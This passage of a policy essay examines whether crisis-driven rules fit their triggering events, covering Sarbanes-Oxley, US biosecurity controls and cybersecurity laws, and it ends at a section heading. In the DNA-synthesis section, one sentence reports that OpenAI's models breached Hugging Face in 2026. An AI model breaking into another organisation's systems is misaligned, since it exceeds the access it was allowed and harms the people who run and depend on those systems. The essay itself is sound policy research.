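Romano's evidence on audit committees is the clearest. In a condensed version, *Quack Corporate Governance*, she reports that no study had found any relation between the committee's independence and the company's performance, whether researchers used accounting measures, market measures, investment strategies or the productivity of long-term assets. Another twelve studies tested whether independence made problems with financial statements less likely, with at best mixed results.

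How much the performance result counts against the rule depends on the rule's purpose. An audit committee is supposed to catch fraud, which is rare, so even a very effective one would barely change average performance. Suppose fraud destroys half of a company's value and an independent committee cuts the yearly chance of it from 1% to 0.5%. The average company then gains a quarter of a percentage point a year. If returns vary between companies with a standard deviation of 40 points, a study would need about 400,000 company-years in each group to have a good chance of detecting that gain. The twelve studies of financial statements are a much fairer test, and their mixed results give Romano's case less force.

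The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also shows that a measure can fit a crisis without being known to prevent one like it. Arthur Andersen audited Enron and sold it consulting services, so banning such sales seemed an obvious remedy. Romano disputed the general claim behind the ban, that these services make audits worse. Illinois's rule that an AI developer and its auditor may hold no financial interest in each other rests on a similar assumption about independence, which is reasonable but needs testing.

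Romano's explanation of how the rules passed matches the theory that a crisis weakens a measure's opponents. The business community and the accounting profession, which would normally have resisted, had lost credibility. She proposed making the rules optional, while others prefer that crisis laws expire unless legislators renew them.

Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, conceded that Congress had drafted the Sarbanes-Oxley Act unevenly and without the usual vetting, but he thought this did not explain the strength of the attacks on it. Many corporate law scholars believed that competition and private contracts already produced good governance, a view the Act rejected. Brown saw signs that governance had improved, but acknowledged that nobody yet had definitive data on whether the costs of some provisions exceeded the benefits. Spence and Prentice also challenged the critics' conclusions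 in *Sarbanes-Oxley as Quack Corporate Governance: How Wise is the Received Wisdom* (2007).

In 2014 John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 papers on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. They found that compliance had been expensive, especially for smaller companies, but that its cost had fallen over time. Financial reporting seemed to have improved, though the research could not firmly credit the Act, and they considered its overall effect on welfare unresolved. A University of Michigan paper was less favourable. It criticised American rules for relying too heavily on independent directors and too little on shareholders, according to the Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *Academic Study Finds Sarbanes-Oxley Reforms had Limited Effects on Corporate Governance* (2017).

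On this record, Romano was right that Congress acted without good evidence for some of its rules. Her stronger charge, that the rules were quackery, remains unproven. Coates and Srinivasan also found that the Act had survived almost intact, which fits the prediction that crisis provisions tend to last. It may have survived because the rules worked, or because companies had already paid to adapt and saw no reason to fight them again.

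### Incidents and public opinion

Legislators may choose a poorly fitting measure because voters want action of any kind. Voters may instead want rules that address what went wrong. An experiment could distinguish between these two possibilities, but the available surveys mostly measure general attitudes.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed people in seven countries and found broad support for regulating AI. Support was higher among people who saw AI as a high risk and among those who knew more about it. Political ideology and trust in government made no significant difference. In a conjoint experiment, respondents also judged packages of rules whose features varied at random, which lets researchers estimate how much each feature raises or lowers a package's appeal. This is a good way to learn which rules people prefer in ordinary times, but the experiment did not vary the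 news, so it can't show whether a crisis would change those preferences.

*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) summarises research finding that support tends to rise when people learn about specific risks, such as misuse in surveillance or discrimination by automated systems. Support also depends on how the regulation is presented, and on ideology, which is at odds with the seven-country result. Learning about a risk is still different from learning that an incident has happened, and a general rise in support doesn't show whether people want a rule that addresses that risk.

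A suitable experiment would randomly assign respondents to read about either the theft of an AI model or something unrelated to AI, then have them rate one measure that addresses theft, such as security standards for laboratories, and one that does not, such as labels on AI-generated pictures. If the theft story raised support for both equally, voters would want any measure, but if it raised support mainly for security standards, a legislator who passed a labelling law would be misreading them.

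The experiment would need to be large. If answers on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, detecting a rise of 0.2 points in support for one measure takes about 900 people in each group. Showing that support for one measure rose 0.2 points more than support for the other takes nearly 1,800 people in each of four groups, if each person rates only one measure. A small study could easily find that an incident raises support for regulation but miss that it raises support for one measure more than the other.

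Surveys can also miss changes in how much people care about AI, because the questions make every respondent think about it, while outside the survey most people are thinking about something else. Where support for regulation is already broad, an incident may make people care more without changing their preferences. Their ratings would then barely move, even as the pressure on legislators to pass something increased.

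## Case histories from biosecurity

American biosecurity policy, which guards against the misuse and accidental escape of dangerous germs, is old enough to show some of the harm that poorly fitting measures do. This harm takes years to appear, so counts of copied text and surveys of voters can't show it. Since 1995 Congress and presidents have adopted biosecurity measures after a truck bomb, a series of anthrax letters, accidents in federal laboratories, a pandemic and the release of ChatGPT. Several of these measures had little to do with what had just happened.

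### Pathogen transfers in the 1996 antiterrorism law

On 19 April 1995 a truck bomb made from fertiliser and fuel killed 168 people at a federal building in Oklahoma City. Congress's main response, the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act, became law on 24 April 1996. Section 511 told the health department to list the germs and toxins that could severely threaten public health and to regulate their transfer. The National Select Agent Registry's official account, *About Us* (2010), traces these controls to the bombing. If so, because the bombers used no germs, the section fails all four questions about fit to the event.

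But the section also had an event of its own. In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man trained as a microbiologist and linked to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a commercial culture collection. He used false letterhead to pass off his home as a laboratory (Morse 2015, *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?*). The company shipped the vials, then became suspicious when he rang to complain about the delay, and police found them unopened in his car. The FBI's Burnham told Congress that Harris had broken no law by possessing plague (1999, *Threat of Bioterrorism in America*), so prosecutors charged him with wire fraud. A federal review then found rules restricting access to dangerous plant and animal pathogens but none for human ones.

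Stephen Morse of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) co-chaired the committee that designed the remedy, and officials presented it to the Senate on 6 March 1996. Six days later Senator Orrin Hatch introduced a bill on it. In his speech (Congressional Record, 1996), he cited the plague order and complained that the CDC's rules were at least six months from publication. The controls were law by late April. Congress had taken a year to pass its response to the bombing, which gave officials time to finish a measure designed for a different event. In the toy comparison, this delay raised *r*.

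The measure fits Harris's plague order well. From 15 April 1997, anyone sending or receiving a listed agent, including plague, had to register with the CDC, so the rule would have covered both Harris and his supplier. It would probably have stopped him, since a forged letterhead was no longer enough, although a forger who posed as a registered laboratory might still have succeeded.

The rule fitted that one case so closely that it missed others. Officials picked the first 42 agents from an existing export-control list and took the containment standards from a laboratory safety manual. Hatch had already pointed out that the manual was written with accidents in mind, not theft. The House Committee on Commerce's *The Threat of Bioterrorism in America* (1999) records a May 1999 hearing at which the subcommittee's chairman, Fred Upton, said that about 120 facilities had registered, against an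 expected 200 to 300. He suspected widespread non-compliance. The rule did not apply to people who had acquired their cultures before April 1997 or who grew them from natural sources, and nobody had to report a theft. Burnham described a man who had made the poison ricin in his basement. Possession alone was legal, and prosecutors struggled to show that he meant to use it as a weapon.

### Screening scientists after the anthrax letters

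In autumn 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores, which infected 22 people and killed five. The FBI asked the CDC for a list of every laboratory that held the strain in the letters. The CDC's list was probably incomplete, because only laboratories that had sent or received anthrax since April 1997 had needed to register.

Congress closed that gap in two steps. The PATRIOT Act, signed on 26 October 2001, made it a crime to possess a biological agent without a peaceful purpose. It also barred people with serious criminal convictions, fugitives, users of illegal drugs, anyone a court had committed to a mental institution, and other "restricted persons" from handling listed agents. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of June 2002, usually called the Bioterrorism Act, required every laboratory possessing a listed agent to register and the government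 to check the names and fingerprints of everyone with access. The new rules took effect on 7 February 2003.

Much of this predated the letters. In May 1999 the Clinton administration had proposed criminalising unauthorised possession and requiring background checks on laboratory staff. At the House hearing, Representative Gene Green objected that background checks would not keep out the many people who work with these agents and have no criminal record until they misuse them. Bart Stupak said that laboratory staff trying to infect personal enemies had committed the known crimes with such agents. Roy Blunt worried that Congress would rush to adopt a "72-hour solution" after an attack. The main weakness of the screening was on the public record more than two years before Congress enacted it.

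In 2010 the Justice Department closed its investigation, concluding that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland, had sent the anthrax letters alone. He had killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors charged him. A National Research Council committee reported in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from, so some doubt remains. If the Justice Department was right, the sender was a government scientist cleared to work on anthrax.

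On that account, the screening covers the right laboratory and applies at the right stage, while a scientist is working with the agent, but it has the wrong trigger. Ivins belonged to none of the barred categories when he is supposed to have sent the letters, and he kept his access to anthrax for years after the screening began, so the screening would not have prevented the attack. Registration of possession would not have prevented it either, but it would have given investigators the list they lacked.

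The government eventually added rules for insiders. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Bioterrorism*, a short official history, lists a presidential review order in January 2009, another order in July 2010 and a final rule in October 2012, eleven years after the letters. The rule designated the 13 most dangerous agents as "Tier 1". People who work with them must now pass a suitability assessment before gaining access and further assessments afterwards, and their institutions must hold yearly briefings on insider threats. These rules fit the FBI's account much better. A panel that later read Ivins's medical records found enough to have disqualified him from a security clearance. A suitability assessment could have uncovered this evidence, which a check against a list could not.

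It is unclear whether the controls have prevented anything. By the end of 2012 more than 400 facilities had registered and the government had approved 13,171 people. Between 2004 and 2010 laboratories filed 727 reports of losses or releases and none of theft. Even with no reported thefts in those seven years, the true rate could have been as high as one every two or three years, and known thefts were rare before the rules too. Theft reports would also probably miss the act the FBI described, because a scientist who secretly grows extra spores takes nothing from the inventory.

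The costs are easier to see but also hard to attribute to the rules. Morse cites a 2010 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* by Dias and colleagues, who counted research papers per million dollars of funding before and after 2002. They compared anthrax and Ebola with *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that the rules do not cover.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
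|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

Dividing by the rise for *Klebsiella* leaves an increase in cost per paper of about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola. The same law applied to both, so much of the difference between them probably has another cause. Funding grew sharply after the letters, and animal tests of drugs and vaccines produce fewer papers per dollar than basic research. Ebola work already required the strictest containment, so the rules may also have added less to its cost. Morse adds that the study did not account for the nature of the research or the rising price of animal experiments. He helped to design the original controls, so he has a reason to look for other explanations, but these are reasonable.

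The number of papers published each year increased, and more institutions took part. In a later survey, 93.4% of researchers agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and they rated personal screening the most effective part of the rules. The rules most likely made research slower and more expensive, but nobody has measured the size of the effect well.

Germany had anthrax hoaxes in 2001 but passed no new biosecurity law. Since 1900 it had required scientists who work with dangerous pathogens to meet educational requirements and hold a state licence. Its officials treated bioterrorism as part of the wider problem of infectious disease, and existing laboratory rules covered most of what they wanted.

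### Smallpox vaccine and air sensors

Two other programmes that followed the letters had already been in preparation for much larger attacks. The CDC had ordered 40 million doses of smallpox vaccine in 2000, and in June 2001 former senior officials had worked through a simulated smallpox attack on American cities in an exercise called Dark Winter. Smallpox, which had not occurred naturally since 1977, spreads from person to person. Anthrax hardly ever does, so the 2001 attack ended when the spores stopped circulating in the post.

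In December 2002, as war with Iraq approached, President Bush announced a smallpox vaccination campaign. The first stage was meant to vaccinate about 500,000 health workers who volunteered, and millions of emergency workers were to follow. By the end of 2003 only about 39,000 civilians had received the vaccine, or 8% of the first target. Many hospitals declined to take part. Congress did not provide compensation for injured volunteers until April 2003, and by then doctors had begun to see heart inflammation in people who had been vaccinated.

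The campaign fails on every question when judged as a response to the letters. It protected hospital staff against a virus that nobody had released, while most of the people infected by the letters had handled mail or worked where it arrived. The campaign fit its intended risk better, but how well is still uncertain. The vaccine still works if people receive it within a few days of exposure, so health departments could have waited for a first case and then vaccinated the people around it. But vaccinating hospital staff beforehand would have saved some time in an outbreak.

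Low uptake limited the harm. Doctors reported about twenty cases of heart inflammation among the first 38,000 civilians vaccinated. At that rate, vaccinating 500,000 people would have produced about 260 cases. Several recipients also had heart attacks, some fatal, but investigators could not firmly link these to the vaccine.

The smallpox vaccine programme later proved useful in a way that nobody had planned. The older vaccine is dangerous for people with weak immune systems, so from 2003 the government paid to develop a safer one, now sold as Jynneos. When mpox, a virus related to smallpox, spread through the United States in 2022, health departments gave more than a million doses of it. Officials had let most of an earlier purchase expire, and supplies ran short at first. The benefit came from research and manufacturing capacity, to which the vaccination campaign itself had added little.

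BioWatch, which President Bush announced in January 2003, used technology that federal laboratories had developed before the 2001 anthrax letters. Air samplers in more than thirty cities draw air through filters, which technicians collect daily and test for the DNA of a few pathogens. The system was meant to detect a large outdoor release early enough for doctors to give antibiotics before people fell ill. But the letters released a small amount of powder inside buildings, so the spores would probably not have reached BioWatch's filters even if the system had been running then.

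By 2014 BioWatch had produced about 150 alarms, none from an attack, and it cost more than $1 billion in its first decade. Many alarms came from harmless relatives of the target germs or from natural traces of the germs themselves. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, concluded in 2015 that the Department of Homeland Security lacked reliable information on what the system could detect. The Postal Service installed anthrax detectors in its large mail-sorting centres, where two of the workers who died had handled the letters. Those detectors fit the event on all four questions. They haven't detected an attack either, so the close fit has not made them more useful in practice, though it did put them in the right place for a repeat.

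### The 2014 pause on risky virus experiments

In 2011 two research teams reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Scientists began to argue over whether governments should fund "gain-of-function" experiments, which give a germ new abilities. Flu researchers voluntarily paused such work for a year from January 2012. The US government adopted a policy for overseeing research that could be misused, but did not impose a general halt.

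In summer 2014 three accidents came to light. CDC staff had sent anthrax samples that they wrongly believed dead to laboratories with lower protection, and dozens of workers may have breathed in spores. Another CDC laboratory had contaminated a mild flu sample with H5N1 and shipped it to a poultry laboratory. Workers at a federal campus in Maryland found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. On 17 October the White House paused federal funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more deadly in mammals.

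None of the three accidents involved such an experiment or met the condition the pause set, so the pause would not have prevented any of them. It covered some of the same institutions, but not the steps at which staff inactivated, labelled or stored samples.

Evidence of carelessness with other germs was still a reasonable basis for pausing work on the most dangerous ones. The danger from a laboratory depends on the chance that a germ escapes and the harm it would do outside, and the accidents gave officials reason to raise their estimate of that chance. If they raised it from one in 1,000 a year to one in 100, the expected harm from every germ would rise tenfold, and the absolute increase would be largest for germs that could cause a pandemic. The argument is weakest where it generalizes from a few federal laboratories to the university laboratories that did much of the flu work.

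The pause stopped about twenty projects, and roughly half later received exemptions. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and introduced a review process for proposals involving potential pandemic pathogens, under which it examined only a handful of projects in the following years.

COVID-19 reopened the debate over gain-of-function research. Some people believe the virus came from a laboratory, while others think the evidence points to animals. A broader policy, issued in 2024, was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* records that an executive order was issued the day before. The order directed agencies to end funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. The office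 missed that deadline in early September 2025. A geneticist who had advised on the drafts told Reason (2025) that he saw no practical reason for the delay.

The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026, 441 days after the order. It no longer relies on lists of germs. It bans federal funding for work on any biological agent if the work seeks, or has a substantial risk of achieving, one of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include greater transmissibility, resistance to useful drugs, a wider range of hosts and the recreation of an extinct germ. Research that only might lead to one of them must go to a new independent review body, which should answer within 90 days. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The ban does not cover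 privately funded research, and according to the policy, only new legislation could stop it all.

How well the order fits the pandemic depends on where the virus came from, which is unresolved. If it passed naturally from animals to people, the order would have done nothing. If it escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, the order's ban on funding research in "countries of concern" would have covered any American money involved but not work that China paid for. The order's sponsors acted on a cause that nobody had established, and it may take decades to learn whether they were right, if anyone ever does.

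The restrictions seem to fit the intended risk less well than in 2014 because they cover much more research. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) says that 40 projects suspended in 2025 will stay suspended, and that about half of them concern tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is an unlikely source of a sudden pandemic. Tuberculosis research also centers partly on drug resistance, which the policy names as a forbidden outcome. The policy keeps the projects suspended until agencies have issued guidance and set up the review. One passage allows 120 days for the guidance, which ended on 17 November 2026, and another allows 180, which end on 16 January 2027.

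Even people who want stricter rules are uneasy. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a long-standing advocate of tighter control, said the policy might prove either too loose or too strict in practice. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thinks it is meant to frighten scientists away from infectious disease research altogether. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) also reports that the complaints centre on the policy's vague wording. Researchers could look up whether a germ was covered under the earlier lists, but each applicant must now judge what an experiment could lead to and sign a statement, and they risk losing funding if they are wrong.

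A measure closer to the 2014 accidents appeared only in August 2026. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to extend laboratory safety rules written nearly fifty years ago for genetic engineering to all biological hazards. NIH's comparison (2026) shows that the rules would cover natural disease-causing germs, and that institutions would have to report every incident in the two highest levels of containment. Accidents with listed agents such as anthrax already had to be reported under the select agent rules. The draft applies to institutions with NIH funding, so the CDC's laboratories, where two of the three accidents happened, might still fall outside it.

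### Gene-synthesis screening and the AI order

Companies that make DNA to order can supply a researcher with the genes of a dangerous virus without anyone handling the virus. Many have screened orders voluntarily since about 2009, and the US health department issued guidance for them in 2010. A company compares the ordered sequence with a database of dangerous ones and, if it finds a match, checks that the customer has a legitimate use before shipping. Biosecurity specialists wanted screening made compulsory because companies that screen bear costs that their competitors can avoid.

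The idea of screening DNA orders gained force from an executive order on AI, which President Biden signed in October 2023, eleven months after the release of ChatGPT. Among other things, the order directed the White House science office to write a screening framework and told agencies to make federal research funding conditional on buying from companies that followed it. The drafters reasoned that a language model might help an unskilled person design or obtain a pathogen, but that the person would still need to buy the DNA. The office published the framework in April 2024 and revised it in September.

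No harmful event preceded the order, so there is no cause for it to have addressed or missed. Screening DNA orders does suit the danger itself. It covers the companies through which the DNA must pass, applies at the point where information becomes material, and checks the sequence regardless of whether a customer learned of it from a chatbot or a textbook. It also fills a gap in the pathogen controls of 1996 and 2002. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* explains that the federal list covers only whole genomes and leaves out shorter dangerous sequences. Screening is still easy to evade. In a 2023 test, researchers ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them.

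The federal framework also covered only buyers with federal money, and it depended on orders that a new president could withdraw. A provision enacted through a measure on another subject can be repealed along with that measure. The screening survived when President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025, but that May his order on biological research told the science office to revise or replace the framework.

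California then wrote the framework into state law. Marc Berman introduced AB 1864 in the state assembly on 11 February 2026, and CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026) records that it became law on 30 September as Chapter 852. It forbids companies to make or sell the covered DNA, or the desktop machines that print it, in California unless they follow the framework and publicly attest that they do. Violations carry a civil penalty of up to $5,000 a day. The rules now apply regardless of how buyers are funded. The law adopts the September 2024 version of the framework, and California Assembly's *AB 1864* (2026) analysis of the May draft says that later federal revisions would have no effect on it. California would therefore keep its standard if Washington adopted a weaker framework, but it would also miss any improvements.

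The bill's timing shows how easily older work can be credited to a later crisis. OpenAI endorsed the bill on 9 September 2026, two months after its models had breached Hugging Face. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, presented it as a safeguard against AI-enabled biological threats and said the company had changed its position on some bills because of recent advances in AI. The breach involved no DNA, and the assembly had passed the bill in May, before the breach. The legislature gave the bill final passage three weeks before OpenAI endorsed it, so the endorsement could influence only the governor.

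### Harm, waste and later use

The clearest harm came from measures that were too broad and placed heavy duties on people far from the danger. The smallpox campaign injured volunteers to protect them from an attack that never came, and would have injured many more if it had met its target. The 2025 suspension halted tuberculosis work that posed little risk of a pandemic. The 2014 pause suited the event that prompted it just as badly, but it stopped only about twenty projects, a modest burden for a plausible gain in safety.

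Screening after the anthrax letters did a different kind of damage by making research somewhat slower and more expensive and by giving the public reason to think that Congress had dealt with the letters, when scientists like the FBI's suspect could still pass every check. Members of Congress had heard that objection in 1999 and needed only to add some assessment of the people already inside, as officials did in 2012, so ignorance doesn't explain the delay. BioWatch was mostly a waste, because the money might have bought hospital laboratories or disease surveillance that would have been useful in any outbreak.

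In two cases, the mismatch between the proposal and the crisis did little harm. The pathogen section of the 1996 law had nothing to do with the Oklahoma City bombing, but its drafters were responding to a real case and wrote a narrow rule for it. Putting gene-synthesis screening in an order on AI likewise had no drawback except a less secure legal footing.

Of the measures that later proved useful, the Jynneos vaccine has the clearest record, because it was used in an outbreak its sponsors had not foreseen. The laboratory register probably comes second. Congress built it in two stages after two different events, and investigators can now get from it the list they could not get in 2001. Screening DNA orders may turn out to matter most, but nobody has yet published a case in which it stopped an attacker.

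## Case histories from cybersecurity

Hackers break into important computer systems every year, while biological attacks are usually decades apart, so a cybersecurity measure that fits badly is soon tested again. Recent American measures also allow a close comparison, because four of them followed both the SolarWinds intrusion, discovered in December 2020, and the Colonial Pipeline ransomware attack of May 2021. A fifth, the information-sharing law of 2015, had been pending for four years when an event prompted its passage.

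### The information-sharing law

In spring 2011 the Obama administration asked Congress to let the Department of Homeland Security regulate cybersecurity at companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power grids. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, set out to defeat the plan, arguing that companies did not need regulation, only more freedom to tell one another about attacks. In *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Knake calls this a brilliant political manoeuvre built on a false problem.

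The shared information is mostly "indicators", the technical traces of an attack. If a bank finds that a web address delivers malicious software, it can pass the address on so that other companies can block it before the attackers reach them. This works best against attackers who reuse their tools. Knake pointed out that industry groups had shared such data since 1998, that antitrust officials had said in 2014 they did not object, and that Homeland Security already ran a programme shielding shared data from regulators and public-records requests. He expected the law to do little good or harm.

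Representative Mike Rogers put the Chamber's idea into a bill, the Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act (CISPA), in November 2011. The House passed it in 2012 and 2013, but it died in the Senate both times. Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a similar Senate bill in July 2014. That November, hackers whom the US government linked to North Korea wiped computers at Sony Pictures and published the company's emails. A House member reintroduced CISPA in January 2015, and FedScoop's *CISPA revived in wake of Sony hack* notes that its text was identical to the 2013 version.

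In June 2015 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps the US government's staff records, disclosed that it had been hacked. The hackers had taken the background-check files of more than 21 million people. Within days Mitch McConnell, the Senate majority leader, said he would attach the Senate's cybersecurity information-sharing bill to the annual defence bill. Roll Call's *McConnell Plans to Package Cybersecurity Bill With NDAA* (2015) quotes him conceding that it "might or might not deal with every aspect" of the breach. SC Magazine's *Senate vote falls short of approving defense act with CISA amendment* reports that the attempt won 56 votes to 40, four short of the 60 it needed. The information-sharing law passed that December as part of a government spending bill.

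The information-sharing law did not fit the OPM breach. The New York Times blamed the breach on outdated detection technology, missing authentication checks, unencrypted data and a failure to act on earlier security recommendations, in a passage quoted in emptywheel's *NYT Buries the Ineffective Cybersecurity Lede* (2015). The law gave companies legal protection for sharing information, which did not address a government agency's neglect of its own systems. Senator Ron Wyden said in October 2015 that he had heard for days that the bill would have prevented the breach, but that supporters had essentially dropped the claim after technologists examined it (Congressional Record). The digital-rights group CDT (2015) also doubted that sharing would have stopped the attacks on Sony or the retailer Target.

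In Mother Jones' *Congress’ Fix for Cyberattacks May Hand the Government More of Your Data* (2015), a Senate committee aide gave the supporters' reply that the bill was meant to reduce future attacks by spreading knowledge of past ones, not to end them all. This is a reasonable defence of the bill's fit to the intended risk. Sharing might even have helped OPM slightly, because investigators suspect that the same group breached both OPM and the health insurer Anthem. But by the time Anthem disclosed its breach in February 2015, the thieves had already copied OPM's background checks and personnel files.

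A separate part of the same statute fits the OPM breach much better. It required federal agencies to encrypt sensitive data and to ask for a second proof of identity besides a password from people who log in remotely or have special privileges. Senators had introduced much of this text in July 2015, after the breach. Congress therefore passed an old remedy and a tailored one together, although the toy comparison in the second section treats them as alternatives.

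Homeland Security built a system called Automated Indicator Sharing to carry out the sharing law. The department's inspector general gives yearly figures in DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025):

| Year | Participating organisations | Indicators and defensive measures shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 |
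| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 |

The number of participants fell by 65% from its peak. The volume of shared items depends on a few large contributors. It collapsed in 2022 when one federal agency, which had shared about 9 million items, stopped sharing over what The Record calls unspecified security concerns. It recovered in 2024 because one cybersecurity platform joined and supplied more than 8 million items. Without that platform, the 2024 total would have been below 2.3 million.

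Sharing more indicators does not necessarily improve defence. DHS OIG (2017) found that the system lacked the context and quality defenders needed, and DHS OIG (2022) found only limited progress. The system costs about $1 million a month, or roughly $114,000 a year for each organisation taking part in 2024. The ten participants who answered the inspector general's latest questions called the system useful, but 125 did not reply.

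The law may still have encouraged sharing outside the government's system, which these figures leave out. GAO, Congress's auditor, credits it with providing information-sharing tools that outsiders previously lacked. But the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) says Homeland Security was already working on the automated system under older powers. So the law's contribution is mainly legal protection. Its recent lapses offered a rough test of how much that protection matters.

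Congress had given the law a ten-year sunset clause because some members worried about the powers it granted (Lawfare, 2025). It expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it on 12 November, let it lapse again at the end of January 2026, revived it on 3 February, and in September moved its expiry to 11 December 2026. Michael Daniel, who leads an industry group that shares threat data, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, though the uncertainty might have discouraged newcomers (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). The protections were missing for only about six weeks, and companies expected them to return, so the small change in sharing is weak evidence that they are unnecessary.

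The fight over renewing the law has little to do with how well it works. The main worry in 2015 was privacy, and recent inspectors' reviews have not found any unlawful sharing of personal information. But Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, will accept a long renewal only with an amendment stopping officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. His Democratic counterpart, Gary Peters, accuses him of confusing the law with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which shares the initials CISA.

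In November 2026, 35 business groups asked for a ten-year renewal of the law for a new reason, arguing that AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws at machine speed (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Faster attacks do make faster sharing more valuable, but the law does not explicitly mention AI, industrial control systems or devices such as home routers. A renewal without changes would leave those gaps in place, and Daniel wants Congress to update the law's definitions.

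### The executive order of May 2021

By late 2019, Russian intelligence officers had broken into the systems of SolarWinds, a Texas company that makes network management software. They hid malicious code in its product as the company built it, and SolarWinds then sent the code to about 18,000 customers in a routine update. The attackers chose about 100 companies and nine federal agencies for closer attention. The government's intrusion detector, which the 2015 statute had told agencies to use, was designed to detect known threats and missed this one. FireEye, a private security firm, found it after being hacked itself.

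The Biden administration began drafting a response early in 2021. On 7 May, before it was finished, criminals locked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half of the fuel used on the American East Coast. The company shut the pipeline, and drivers queued for petrol. President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on 12 May. The White House presented it as a response to both events, but its provisions differ greatly in how relevant they are to each.

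| Part of the order | SolarWinds | Colonial Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Security standards for software sold to the government | Addresses how the attackers got in | Does not apply |
| Better logs and detection software in agencies | Could have shortened the intrusion | Does not apply |
| Contract terms requiring the government's technology suppliers to report breaches | Reaches SolarWinds and similar firms | Colonial was not such a supplier |
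| Encryption and a second proof of identity in agencies | Little use, since the attackers forged the credentials that follow a login | Right remedy, wrong organisation |
| A board to review major incidents | Named as its first subject | Could review it if officials chose |

Colonial's attackers had used a stolen password on an old remote-access account that did not require a second proof of identity. The order required agencies to fix this weakness but could only encourage private companies to do so. It therefore fails on coverage for Colonial, but it fits SolarWinds well because the president could use federal purchasing to put pressure on the supplier.

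The order promoted the "software bill of materials", a list of the components inside a program. This measure fits the SolarWinds attack less well than it seems to. The malicious code would probably not have appeared on such a list, because the attackers inserted it while SolarWinds was building the program. The lists were better suited to a serious flaw in Log4j, a free component used in thousands of products. Researchers disclosed that flaw in December 2021, after the order, and organisations spent weeks working out which of their programs contained Log4j.

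Agencies carried out much of the order on paper. Congress's auditors reported in April 2024 that agencies had fully completed 49 of its 55 leadership and oversight requirements. They did worse on logging, which matters more for detecting long-running espionage. Only three of 23 large agencies had reached the required level by the August 2023 deadline. The government took until 2024 to turn the software standards into a form on which suppliers vouched for their own practices. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the instruction that had made the form compulsory, so each agency now decides what assurance to ask for.

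### The Cyber Safety Review Board

Security researchers had argued for years that computing needed something like the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes. The board is independent of the agency that regulates airlines, has full-time investigators, and can demand evidence. It publishes the causes of each crash so that the industry can learn from them.

Executive Order 14028 set up a Cyber Safety Review Board on this model and directed it to start with SolarWinds, an event that fit its trigger almost perfectly. But when Homeland Security appointed the 15 members in February 2022, it assigned them Log4j instead, and they never reviewed SolarWinds. Log4j was a fair choice if officials wanted advice on an urgent danger, since people were still repairing their systems and others had already studied SolarWinds.

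The omission may still have done harm. The SolarWinds attackers got into some victims' Microsoft email by stealing the secret keys used to confirm users' identities. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of the US commerce secretary, the ambassador to China and others. A review of SolarWinds in 2022 would have had reason to examine how companies protect such keys. It is impossible to say whether Microsoft would then have found the weakness in its own systems, because the two thefts involved different kinds of key.

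The board's best work was its report on the 2023 intrusion, published in April 2024. It concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion, which resulted from a series of avoidable errors, and that the company needed to overhaul its security culture. Security specialists had doubted that a board including people from large technology companies would criticise one of those companies so bluntly. Microsoft's president accepted responsibility before Congress that June, and the company tied part of its executives' pay to security. The report also described how the State Department had detected the hackers using detailed logs it had paid extra for, while other victims, who lacked those logs, had noticed nothing.

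The board lacked the features that make its model durable. Its members worked part-time and could not compel anyone to give evidence. In 2023 Homeland Security asked Congress to establish the board in law and give it subpoena power, but Congress did not act. In January 2025 the new administration ended the membership of all the department's advisory committees, including this one. The board was then investigating a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks, and gabsherm cites its end as an example of lost expertise. People who want an accident investigator for AI can learn as much from the board's legal basis as from its reports.

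### The reporting law that still waits for its rule

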